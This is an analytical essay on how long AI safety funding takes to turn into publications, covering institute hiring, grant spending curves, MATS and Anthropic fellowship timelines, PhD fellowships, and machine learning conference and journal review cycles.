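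Publication dates make the institute look slower than it was. It had tested at least one unreleased model before the May post, and by its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that it could not publish all of its results because they often contained sensitive material.

The lag can also be underestimated. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), published only four months after the chair arrived, mentions recent papers by the team and its partners. People who had joined since July had probably begun some of that research in their previous jobs, so crediting it to the Taskforce's money would make the lag look far too short.

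The Taskforce took thirteen months from its funding announcement to its first technical post on evaluations, even though it had £100 million, the prime minister's backing and an existing department to handle contracts. Few new organisations will have all three. The post came almost eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, so institutions that governments created in response to ChatGPT can explain very little of the rise in papers in 2023.

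### How grantees spend the money over time

Hiring delays show up in a grant's spending. The best evidence comes from biomedical research in the United States. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) used payment records from 31 universities to track spending on R01 grants, the main National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants for independent laboratories. For grants of three to six years, monthly spending rose during the first year, then stayed fairly level until the last year, when it fell steadily.

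A hypothetical three-year grant starting on 1 January 2022 illustrates how much a hiring delay matters. In the first case, spending rises steadily from zero to its full level over twelve months, stays there for twelve, and falls steadily back to zero over the last twelve. In the second, the same pattern starts nine months late because the grantee has to hire, and the funder extends the end date by nine months.

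| Year | Even spread | Rise, level, fall | Same, after nine months of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33% | 25% | 2% |
| 2023 | 33% | 50% | 36% |
| 2024 | 33% | 25% | 48% |
| 2025 | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The rise and fall in spending move money from the start and end of the grant into the middle, but they do not change the average date of spending because the slow start and slow finish balance. Hiring has a much larger effect, leaving almost no spending in the first calendar year. The third pattern resembles the estimate for the 2015 grants, in which grantees spent nothing in the year of award and 37% in the next.

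NIH grants are an imperfect guide to spending in AI safety. The NIH releases money in yearly portions, which limits how unevenly a laboratory can spend it, and most of the cost is staff. An AI safety group might spend heavily on computing in its first month. If a grant renews funding for a team that is already fully staffed, spending may hardly rise.

Gaps between grants also cause delays. Tham compared laboratories whose NIH grant renewals arrived more than 30 days late with those renewed on time. Among laboratories with a single R01 grant, the late group spent on average 26% less per month over the two years around the expiry date, and 94% less at the lowest point. Their spending began to fall before the old grant ran out and took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Laboratories with several R01 grants kept their spending stable. The delays were not random, so some of the difference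 may reflect the laboratories themselves. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the gaps reduced publications.

If this carries over to AI safety, a small nonprofit with one main funder could lose most of a year to a late renewal, even if the funder eventually pays in full.

### When money is not what is missing

In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund made a grant to Ought, a nonprofit trying to put ideas about AI alignment into practice. Repeating its reasoning from the previous round, the fund kept the grant small because it understood that hiring was holding Ought back more than funding was. It also wanted to give Ought another source of income, since two funders provided almost all of its money.

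An organisation in that position cannot turn a larger grant into research any sooner. Suppose it can take on *r* people a year, at even intervals, and receives enough money for *k* people. The average wait before a recruit starts is

(*k* + 1) ÷ 2*r* years.

If an organisation can hire two people a year and receives money for two, the average wait for a recruit to start is nine months. If it receives money for six, the average is twenty-one months, and the last recruit starts after three years. Either way, it has two new people at the end of the first year. A sudden increase in funding therefore lengthens the average delay, so delays measured in years of low funding will underestimate those that follow a sharp rise.

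The formula assumes that *r* stays the same. But *r* may rise as recruits become experienced enough to train others, and then the largest growth comes some years after the money. The organisation can also see results sooner by spending on computing or on more hours from its existing staff. Funders may instead give the extra money to new organisations, which adds hiring capacity to the field but also adds the delays of setting up an organisation.

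The Taskforce had trouble hiring researchers despite its budget. Hogarth said the hardest part of building it was persuading leading researchers to join the government, since companies paid far more and had more prestige. In February 2024 the institute was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, which required adding about three a month. Between February and May it added roughly two a month.

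Organisations often lack people who can supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a few beginners well, however much money there is for salaries. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, projects that research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, yet many programmes accept fewer participants than they have room for. A large supply of trained beginners shortens the search for candidates but doesn't give anyone more time to manage them.

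Experienced people do not always move quickly either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from fields such as law, policy and operations as well as technology, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what a machine learning professor would face when changing topic without changing jobs.

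Funders can run short of staff too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few advisers to find and check projects. The article is also a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has a strong incentive to stress the shortage. Such a shortage delays the decision to make a grant rather than the work that follows it.

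## Short research fellowships and PhD study

Employers can only hire people who are ready to do the research, so funders also pay to train more researchers. A short fellowship takes a few months. A new PhD position takes six or seven years from the funder's decision to graduation, but the student will usually publish well before then.

### The MATS calendar

MATS pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers, who meet them at least once a week while they work on a project. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started it in late 2021 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. It is now an independent nonprofit, and the initials stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026).

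MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which describes an early cohort, also gives the timetable for autumn 2026. Applications closed on 7 June. Coding tests, work tests and interviews ran until late July, and offers went out in late July and early August. The research began on 28 September and was due to end on 4 December. Applicants therefore waited sixteen weeks from the deadline to the start of the ten-week programme.

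The next cohort has a similar calendar. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives a deadline of 6 September 2026 for a twelve-week programme that starts nineteen weeks later, on 19 January 2027. MATS was much faster in autumn 2022, when it closed applications on 24 October, replied on 2 November and started online training on 7 November. Research in Berkeley began in January.

Fellows can apply for an extension, which typically begins about two weeks after the main programme and lasts six to twelve months, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants. A fellow who started in September 2026 and stays for the six-month extension will finish around June 2027, a year after applying to the main programme.

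Open Philanthropy paid for the early MATS cohorts mainly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. The table lists Open Philanthropy's award dates beside MATS's dates.

| Cohort | Award date | Amount | Applications closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with a trial | November 2021 | $195,000 | Not known | Trial from late October 2021 |
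| Summer 2022 | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | 22 May 2022 | Summer 2022 |
| Winter 2022–23 | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | 24 October 2022 | From January 2023 |
| Summer 2023 | June 2023 | $428,942 | 7 May 2023 | Summer 2023 |
| Winter 2023–24 | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | 17 November 2023 | From January 2024 |
| Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Not known | Summer 2024 and early 2025 |

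The amounts for the first three cohorts come from Open Philanthropy, including its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* and its page on the third cohort. The later amounts come from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, and from Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The table excludes separate grants the funder made in 2023 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that paid the fellows' stipends.

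MATS closed applications before the month of the award in two cases and during it in another, but in summer 2022 *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* announced an extended deadline about a month after the award. MATS therefore seems to have recruited expecting funding, and selection mostly overlapped with the funder's own process instead of following it. Research then began within about three months of the award, except for the winter 2024–25 cohort, which started about eight months after it only because one award covered two cohorts.

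The first cohort started even sooner, before the month of the award. The organisers announced on 5 December 2021 that a trial had been running for six weeks, according to the copy of the announcement in Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Participants planned to post ten to fifteen pieces between 7 and 17 December, summarising and expanding on other people's posts. The mentor used these pieces to decide who could go on to original research, so a publication lag measured to them would be misleadingly short.

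### From the main programme to a paper

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort who stayed on from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Almost all of them wanted the extension because their research had only just gained momentum and was far from publishable. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found funding. Many planned their work around conference deadlines in late May.

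About 75% of the extension fellows published results in some form, including blog posts and code. The retrospective gives a figure of 57% for reviewed papers, but describes it in one place as a share of the fellows who published and in another as a share of all the fellows. The share of all the fellows who had a reviewed paper is therefore either 43% or 57%.

Open Philanthropy's award for this cohort is dated November 2023. Research began two months after that date, the extension ended after eight months, and MATS asked about careers after thirteen. By then, 61% of the 18 people who replied were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. In a separate breakdown by type of position, 22% of respondents were doing PhDs, and some of them may also be among the 61%. For some people, then, the short fellowship comes before a PhD rather than replacing it.

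A fellow without a finished paper may also find it harder to move on from the programme. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that publication records were an obstacle for more than 60% of fellows at the end of that winter's main programme.

### Why recent cohorts seem to publish less

Someone who finished a fellowship in March has had less time to publish than someone who finished two years earlier. Today's publication count will therefore be lower for the recent cohort, even if the two cohorts are equally good. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that some results come after the observation period ends and are not counted.

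The best data come from the 10 May 2026 analysis of fellow selection. It lists no author or publisher, but it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it, because it uses MATS's internal application records and mentor ratings and was meant to help design the selection of the autumn 2026 cohort.

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many fellows have at least one publication in a tracker of alumni. It numbers extensions separately from main programmes, so cohort 8.0 is the main programme of summer 2025 and 8.1 is the extension that followed. The tracker lists each person under the latest cohort they joined, so the rows for main programmes up to 8.0 contain only people who did not join the extension. Cohort 9 did not yet have a separate extension row.

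| Cohort | Months from start to May 2026 | Main programme only | Extension | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 28 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | about 23 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | about 16 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 11 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 4 | 12 of 87 | none listed | 14% |

(Another table in the same analysis gives 13 publishing fellows for cohort 9, not 12.)

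The analysis allows cohort 9 about six months to publish, but the programme was due to run from 5 January to 27 March 2026, according to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. On 10 May, only four months had passed since the planned start and six weeks since the planned end.

How much of the fall to 14% comes from censoring? The number in the tracker is the product of three things:

fellows with a publication so far = fellows in the cohort × share who will ever publish × share of those whose first publication is already out

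By May 2026, 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9 had a publication. If the cohort eventually publishes at the same rate as cohort 7, about 67 fellows will have one, and those 12 are 18% of them. If cohort 9 is much weaker and only 28% ever publish, the 12 are half of the eventual publishers. We therefore can't tell from the May 2026 count alone whether few fellows had published because the cohort is recent or because it is weaker.

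Other evidence makes it unlikely that the cohort was bad. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that mentors rated cohort 9 at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 or 7.3 for each of the previous three cohorts. It also attributes the apparent decline in publications largely to recent cohorts having had less time to publish.

Censoring has a stronger effect on outcomes that take longer to appear. The average number of citations per fellow falls from 45.9 in extension 5.1 to 8.3 in extension 8.1, while the share of fellows with a publication falls only from 76% to 63%. Citations take longer because a paper has to come out before anyone can cite it, and the people citing it then have to finish their own papers.

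### Why the cohorts do not form a clean curve

Read from bottom to top, the table is a rough guide to how publications accumulate in a single cohort, with 14% of fellows publishing within four months, 59% within eleven and 77% within sixteen. It is only a rough guide because each row is a different cohort. Cohort 5 has had the longest time to publish but stands at 65%, whereas the share of a single cohort that has published cannot fall over time.

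The extension complicates the comparison most. Extension fellows have already convinced a mentor that their research is promising, and they get more months to finish it. In all four pairs, they publish more often than fellows who left after the main programme. Comparing the 12 of 87 who published in cohort 9 with the 47 of 75 in extension 8.1 therefore compares a whole intake with a selected part of another. Combining the two parts of cohort 8 reduces this problem but still leaves a large gap, with 59% publishing in cohort 8 and 14% in cohort 9.

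The numbers are also small. If the 21 people in cohort 8.0 were a random sample, the 10 who published would be compatible with a true publication rate of about 28% to 68%. The same calculation for cohort 9 gives about 8% to 23%. Chance can therefore explain many of the differences between older cohorts, but not cohort 9's rate, which is the lowest.

Mentors, subjects and support also changed from one cohort to the next. Someone whose mentor wants a conference paper will probably appear in a publication tracker sooner than someone writing policy advice. During the fourth cohort's extension, MATS began giving extension fellows dedicated research managers, who help with planning and writing, and it expanded this support for the fifth. People who return for another cohort move to a later row in the tracker, so the early rows lose some of their most persistent members. This may be why the tracker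 lists 25 people in extension 5.1, although 36 took part.

A MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 covers some of the same cohorts at an earlier stage, and its results by cohort appear in another part of MATS's selection analysis. Converting the percentages back into people and combining each main programme with its extension gives 17 of 23 respondents with a publication in cohort 6 (74%), 22 of 30 in cohort 7 (73%) and 12 of 33 in cohort 8 (36%). The shares for cohorts 6 and 7 are only slightly below the tracker's figures from May 2026. Cohort 8 had started on 16 June 2025, and the tracker later shows 59% for it.

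The figures changed little for the older cohorts and rose sharply for the youngest, which is the pattern censoring would produce. This pattern also suggests that most MATS fellows who ever publish do so within about a year of starting.

The survey is biased, though, because people chose whether to answer and successful alumni were probably more willing. All ten respondents from cohort 5 reported a publication, but the tracker lists one for only 65% of that cohort. Respondents from cohort 8 reported more publications within about three and a half months than cohort 9 has after four months. Some respondents may have counted blog posts or work they had begun elsewhere. The real rise in cohort 8 could well be larger than the rise from 36% to 59%.

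MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in the first half of 2024. It received 72 replies, from 46% of those eligible, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a post on the forum LessWrong, which 45% had written. A count of conference papers or preprints would omit many of these early results.

In the same survey, 78% thought that without MATS they would probably, or at least possibly, not have produced their publication. 14% thought the programme had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six. These are guesses, "possibly" is vague, and the free housing, stipend and mentor that respondents received may have influenced their answers. But the responses suggest that at least some fellows would have published anyway, only later.

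The share of fellows who publish is also not enough to predict the number of papers. In mid-2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, about one for every three alumni. Most fellows in nearly all of the older groups had published, so many must have co-authored the same papers. If 70% of 50 new fellows published, working in pairs that each wrote one paper, they would add about 18 papers rather than 35.

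Dates on a programme's own website also need checking. While applications due on 7 June 2026 were still open, MATS's page on the summer 2022 cohort listed a paper dated 7 May 2026 with 144 citations. A paper would not normally collect that many citations in a month, so the date is probably when someone added the entry.

### Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic started its own fellowship in 2025 and pays for the fellows itself, so there is no outside grant to wait for. Anthropic asked for applications to the first cohort by 20 January 2025 and planned to start in mid-March, eight weeks later. The 10 to 15 fellows would work for six months, each aiming to finish a paper as first or joint first author by the end.

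One project came out much sooner, between ten and eleven weeks after the planned start. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led work on a software library for tracing how a language model arrives at its output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library on 29 May. Anthropic's researchers had already invented the method, two of them mentored the project, and another organisation built the connection to its own website. A fellow who joins research in progress can release work before a fellow at MATS finishes the main programme.

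Anthropic later shortened the fellowship to four months but lengthened the wait to start for some people. Applications due on 12 January 2026 were for cohorts starting in May and July. By then, more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers, according to Anthropic's job advert. In late 2026, when more than 200 people had taken part, Anthropic said over 65% had published work from the fellowship.

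Right-censoring would produce a fall like this, since a fast-growing programme always has a large proportion of recent fellows, who have had less time to publish. The two figures may also measure different things, because a paper can exist for months before it is published. Four months also leave less time for writing than six. Estimating how much each cause contributed to the decline would require figures for each cohort.

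### PhD fellowships: students already enrolled

In May 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded about $1,245,000 over five years to support seven doctoral students, the first class of its AI fellowship (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*). It added eight students in May 2019 (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*) and chose another ten in 2020 from more than 380 applicants.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship's application calendar followed the university year. Candidates for the 2021 class had to apply by 26 October 2020 (UCSB GradPost, *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications*, 2020). For the 2022 class, the deadline was 29 October 2021, with reference letters due a week later (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021). Good Ventures dates that class's award to April 2022, about six months after the deadline (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*). A new student would start the following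 autumn, nearly a year after applying.

Most of the fellows were already doing a PhD, so they did not have to wait to start one. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2021 class lists one incoming student and four already enrolled, although its opening paragraph mentions only four fellows. For the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy reported three incoming students and eight already enrolled, bringing the total across the two classes to 12 enrolled students out of 16 fellows. One of the 12, Adam Gleave, was in the fifth year. Ruth Fong, a fellow in the first class, was also already a doctoral student at Oxford when selected from more than 180 applicants, according to the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*.

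A student in the middle of a doctorate already has a supervisor, a topic and often a half-finished paper, so they may well publish within a year of the award, and the paper may have nothing to do with the award. Open Philanthropy invited applications from students interested in any area of AI and did not require fellows to change topic. Students who already had funding could also apply, and for them the fellowship offered a community and more freedom, which may have influenced their later work. Their first-year publications are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

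The Future of Life Institute also funds doctoral students through its Vitalik Buterin fellowships. Five members of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class held one, and the two funders split the cost equally. Open Philanthropy calls them postdoctoral fellows on its page, but all five were current or incoming PhD students, including all three incoming students in the class. Adding up the two funders' lists of fellows would count these five people twice.

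The award date can also come well before the fellow uses the money. Cassidy Laidlaw, another member of the 2022 class, deferred the fellowship until 2023.

### PhD fellowships: new places

Even an award to an incoming student does not necessarily create a PhD place. By April 2022 the three incoming students already knew where they would study, and ETH Zurich or Berkeley would probably have found other money for at least some of them. The fellowship may still have created a place indirectly if a department used the money it saved to admit another student, but that student would arrive a year later and would not be listed as a fellow.

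To be sure of creating a PhD place, a funder has to promise the money before the department makes its offers. If the admissions deadline is in mid-December, as assumed earlier, a student funded by money promised in April 2021 starts in autumn 2022, and one funded by money promised at the end of December 2021 starts in autumn 2023.

One to two years is a reasonable assumption for how long a new student needs to produce a first paper, if the student has to take courses and learn the subject. Some students arrive with experience and will be quicker. Two of the three incoming students in 2022, Erik Jenner and Cynthia Chen, had worked with CHAI at Berkeley before starting.

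Funders expect a PhD to take about five years. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes funding through the fifth year of the PhD. Bergal's announcement offered up to five years of support with possible renewal, which suggests that the funder expected some students to take longer. On a five-year schedule, a student who starts in autumn 2022 graduates in 2027 at the earliest.

*Research funding of U.S. doctorate students who graduated from 21 UMETRICS institutions*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports that doctoral graduates in mathematics and computer science had research funding for an average of 27.1 months. It covers people who graduated between the 2014 and 2017 academic years. The degree itself takes longer, and other sources such as teaching can pay for the remaining time.

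These students drew on an average of 3.4 grants each, so a dissertation may depend on several funding decisions from different years. An AI safety grant to a professor may pay for only part of it. The effect of a personal fellowship that covers all the remaining years is easier to trace.

### How soon a decision of 2021 would show

Suppose a funder decides in April 2021 to spend money on training. The table shows the timeline for each path, assuming that an existing short fellowship starts in July, a PhD student's first paper comes after one to two years, and the degree takes five years.

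| Path | Research starts | First publication | Training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship with a six-month extension | July 2021 | Late 2021 to late 2022 | Spring 2022 |
| Student already enrolled | Already under way | Often within a year | 2021 to 2025 |
| Incoming student who has a place | Autumn 2021 | Autumn 2022 to autumn 2023 | 2026 |
| New doctoral place | Autumn 2022 | Autumn 2023 to autumn 2024 | 2027 |

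The dates for the short fellowship are based on MATS publication rates. If a cohort that started in July 2021 published at the same rate as cohorts 7 and 8, 59% of its members would have a publication by June 2022 and 77% by November 2022. Almost all first publications would come before 2023. If the decision came in November 2021 and the cohort started in January 2022, 59% would have a publication by December 2022, and most of the remaining first publications would come in the first half of 2023.

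Early programmes were probably slower than this. MATS planned extensions of only two months for the winter 2022–23 cohort, compared with at least six now, and had not yet introduced research managers. It did not exist in April 2021. Its first grants were also small. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative roughly $3.25 million for the first three cohorts, awarding 6% of it in 2021 and the rest in 2022.

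Funding existing PhD students rather than new places can bring the first publication forward by up to two or three years. The four fellows of 2021 who were already enrolled could have published that same year, while a student whose place was created by a funding decision made at the same time would have had a first paper in late 2023 at the earliest. The longer delay therefore does not apply to most of the people Open Philanthropy chose, but their quick papers were probably not a result of its money.

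Open Philanthropy selected 41 doctoral fellows in the five classes from 2018 to 2022, while MATS took 31 fellows in summer 2022 alone. But a doctoral student keeps publishing for years with the award's support, so lag weights for the whole degree have to include the papers after the first.

Some doctoral fellows also start to train others within five years. Jenner, who was about to begin a PhD in spring 2022, was a MATS mentor by January 2024. Collin Burns, the only incoming student in the 2021 class, was on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for the 2026 cohorts. The fellows they mentor will publish their own papers, which will be recorded under a different programme and a later grant.

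## From finished research to a dated publication

A researcher who finishes a project can put it online the same day. A conference paper on the same work takes at least another five months, and a journal article often takes more than a year. The work's publication year can therefore depend on which of these dates someone counts.

The first public version may be a forum post or a preprint. A conference paper then has separate dates for submission, acceptance, the meeting and the proceedings. The proceedings can come out after the meeting. During its 2023 meeting, the machine learning conference ICML told visitors that the proceedings were still to come. Three days before the 2026 meeting, MCML (2026), a German research centre, listed its ICML papers as "To be published. Preprint available."

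The preprint date is normally the closest of these to the end of the research, but authors choose when to post. Some post as soon as they have a draft, and others wait for a deadline or an acceptance. According to NeurIPS (2019), authors had posted to arXiv 54% of that year's submissions to NeurIPS, another large conference. A count of preprints would have missed the rest or given them later dates.

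Authors often present early results at a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference, and send the full paper to a main conference later. One project can therefore appear twice in a list of publications, with different dates. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS suggested a submission date of 29 August, about three and a half months before the workshops.

### The conference calendar

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main general machine learning conferences. The table shows one full cycle, with dates from NeurIPS, ICLR's *Call for Papers*, and AIScholar's listings *ICML 2026* and *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*.

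| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Meeting opens | Months to decision | Months from decision to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 6 December 2026 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Authors who finish on a random day and will submit to any of the three conferences wait two months on average for a deadline. The conference opens about six and a half months after the deadline, so the average delay from finished research to conference is about eight and a half months if the paper is accepted the first time.

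Each deadline comes just after another conference's decisions. In 2026, authors had three days between ICLR's decisions and ICML's deadline, and six days between ICML's decisions and the NeurIPS deadline. According to ICLR's call for papers, the next ICLR deadline was 25 September, one day after the NeurIPS decisions. ICLR's author guidelines instead give 16 September, which would have been too early for anyone waiting to hear from NeurIPS. Abstracts are due several days before full papers, so some authors have to register an abstract before they know whether they will need it.

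### What a rejection adds

Good papers often fail at the first attempt. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge some of its submissions separately. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted. The figure was 49.5% in a smaller experiment in 2014. If papers of this quality have a 50% chance of acceptance each time and their authors always resubmit at once, half get in at the first attempt, a quarter after one rejection and an eighth after two. The average is one rejection per paper.

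With three conferences a year, a rejection delays a paper by four months on average, but the delay depends on which conference rejects it. On the 2026 calendar, ICML meets two and a half months after ICLR, and NeurIPS meets five months after ICML, so moving to the next conference in either case keeps the paper in the same calendar year. Moving from NeurIPS to the next ICLR delays the paper by about four and a half months and always pushes it into the following year, because NeurIPS meets in December.

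In 2024, NeurIPS rejected a paper on how deeply safety training changes a language model that later became one of ICLR 2025's best papers, according to *Position* (2025). The rejected paper's senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly in between. ICLR opened on 24 April 2025, according to ServiceNow AI Research's *International Conference of Learning Representations (ICLR), 2025*, so the rejection moved the publication of essentially the same research from 2024 to 2025.

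Authors who need to run new experiments lose more time. Someone who received a rejection from ICLR on 25 January 2026 and could not revise the paper in three days had to wait for the NeurIPS deadline in May. The paper would then appear in December, seven and a half months after the ICLR meeting.

We have no good figure for how many accepted papers had first been rejected elsewhere, because NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. The best available estimate comes from a post on a researcher's channel. *NeurIPS 2020 stats* used overlapping submissions to conclude that about a third of the 3,013 papers sent to ICLR 2021 were NeurIPS rejections. If ICLR accepted these at the same rate as other submissions, NeurIPS had rejected about a third of the accepted papers a few weeks earlier. The share with any earlier rejection would be higher, since other conferences had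 rejected some of the papers.

Resubmitted papers may do better than new ones. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that papers posted online more than three months before the ICLR deadline were accepted more often in each of four years, and suggests that many of them had been rejected before. But well-known researchers may be more likely to post early, which could also explain the higher acceptance rate. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), by contrast, reports that inexperienced reviewers are biased against papers they know to be resubmissions.

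Many rejected papers never reach another conference, though estimates of how many differ widely. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed 24,900 ICLR rejections and found that 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. But in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) could verify later citations for 69.8% of eligible ICLR rejections, which would be hard if most had never reappeared. Withdrawn papers probably explain part of the gap. Wang excluded them and had only 10,625 rejections for 2017 to 2024, so the larger sample very likely includes them. A bibliographic record can also refer to the copy on ICLR's own review site, so a paper can have one without reappearing elsewhere.

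Resubmissions are also difficult to match, because authors change titles, abstracts and co-authors. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) checked candidate matches by hand and found resubmissions of 446 out of 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. The 71.2% therefore probably overestimates how much research was abandoned.

### Journals

Researchers can submit to a journal at any time, but the journal has no conference date by which it must decide. Day, an analyst at the publication database Web of Science, writes that going from manuscript to publication often takes 100 days or more. Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, gives a range of months to years and places computer science among the slower fields. Lorig wants to abolish journals, but the range is not unusual. A rejection can add three to six months if the authors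 try another journal of similar standing, according to *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025).

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* gives each paper a number that begins with the year of submission, so its delays are easy to check. NeurIPS (2026) lists 15 numbered papers from the journal that it invited for presentation. One came out in the year of submission, eight came out the next year and six the year after that. NeurIPS chose these from papers the journal had already accepted, so they may not be typical.

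Conference dates can be misleading for journal work. The same list includes *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose. The preprint appeared in October 2023, but the NeurIPS presentation is in December 2026, so using the conference date would put the paper about three years too late.

### One project finished in October 2022

A hypothetical small team finishes a study of deceptive behaviour in language models in mid-October 2022. It writes a forum summary, then posts a preprint two weeks later. The ICLR deadline has just passed, so the team submits to ICML, which lists a paper deadline of 26 January 2023. ICML rejects the paper, and the team sends it to NeurIPS in May.

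| Version | Date | Year counted |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 17 October 2022 | 2022 |
| Preprint | 31 October 2022 | 2022 |
| First conference submission (ICML) | 26 January 2023 | 2023 |
| Acceptance by NeurIPS | September 2023 | 2023 |
| Presentation at NeurIPS | December 2023 | 2023 |
| Journal article, if submitted in November 2022 instead | 2023 or 2024 | 2023 or 2024 |

If ICML had accepted the paper, the team would have presented it at the July 2023 conference (IEEE Information Theory Society, *ICML 2023*). The rejection delays the presentation by five months, but it still falls in 2023. If NeurIPS also rejected the paper, it would move to ICLR in May 2024. The journal dates assume a delay of one or two calendar years, which was the delay for 14 of the 15 papers above.

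The team finished the work six weeks before ChatGPT came out, but the paper's conference date is a year after the release, so readers could mistake it for a response to ChatGPT.

The choice matters even more for a whole field that is growing fast. Suppose researchers finish 50 safety projects in 2021, 100 in 2022 and 200 in 2023, spread evenly through each year, and eventually publish all of them.

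| Date used | Typical delay | "2023 output" |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, posted at once | None | 200 |
| Conference, accepted first time | 8½ months | About 130 |
| Conference, after one rejection | 12½ months | About 100 |
| Journal | 2 years | 50 |

The largest count is four times the smallest, although all four describe the same research. The choice of date changes when growth appears to happen, but not the growth rate here, because every series doubles each year once the earlier doubling reaches it. Mixing dates is worse, since a count that used conference dates up to 2022 and preprint dates from 2023 would show a false jump.

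### Work that never reaches a conference

Some of the field's work, such as the AI Safety Institute's first evaluation post, has no conference or journal date. AI companies also publish long technical reports that they may never submit to a conference or journal. Such work can come out a few days after it is written, unless the organisation holds it back for security or commercial reasons.

A count of conference papers leaves all this out, which makes the field look smaller and slower than it is. The count probably misses more work from some groups than from others, because a university student needs reviewed papers to get a job, while a company researcher or an independent one paid by a small grant may not. If most early grants went to people outside universities, conference counts would miss much of what those grants produced.

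Forum posts are hard to count because a post can report six months of experiments or an afternoon's thoughts, and one project may produce several. A fair count needs a threshold for what qualifies as research, and it should treat a post, a preprint and a conference paper on the same work as one item, dated by whichever came first. Applying these rules takes a lot of reading. Even abandoned papers can be dated if they were submitted to ICLR, which keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions online with the authors' names.

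### Faster research and fuller conferences

ICLR submissions nearly quadrupled from 4,966 in 2023 (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025) to 19,525 for the 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). ICML submissions doubled in one year, from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 in 2026 (ICML, 2026).

Review hasn't taken much longer as a result. ICML met just under six months after its deadline in 2023 and just over five months after it in 2026, and it plans a gap of just over six months for 2027. Organisers book a venue long in advance, so they have to find more reviewers or have papers reviewed less carefully instead of taking longer. In late 2025 someone stole and published the identities of many ICLR authors and reviewers, and the organisers had to reset scores and reassign papers. They gave the people making decisions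 substantially more time, and the meeting still opened in April.

The chance of rejection has hardly changed either. ICML accepted 28% of submissions in 2023, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*, and 27% in both 2025 and 2026. But there are now far more rejected papers to resubmit. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated academic research using language models. When the number of simulated researchers was growing, resubmissions made up 61% of all submissions by the tenth year. That is nearly twice the rough estimate for ICLR 2021, though real conferences may not reach that share.

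New conference rules will delay some papers. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows each author at most 20 submissions, and only one on which no author is experienced enough to review. ICLR acknowledges that this may hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good papers to resubmit. Fellows who publish with an established mentor will mostly avoid the one-paper limit, but a group of beginners working without one might have to hold a second paper for ICML, four months later.

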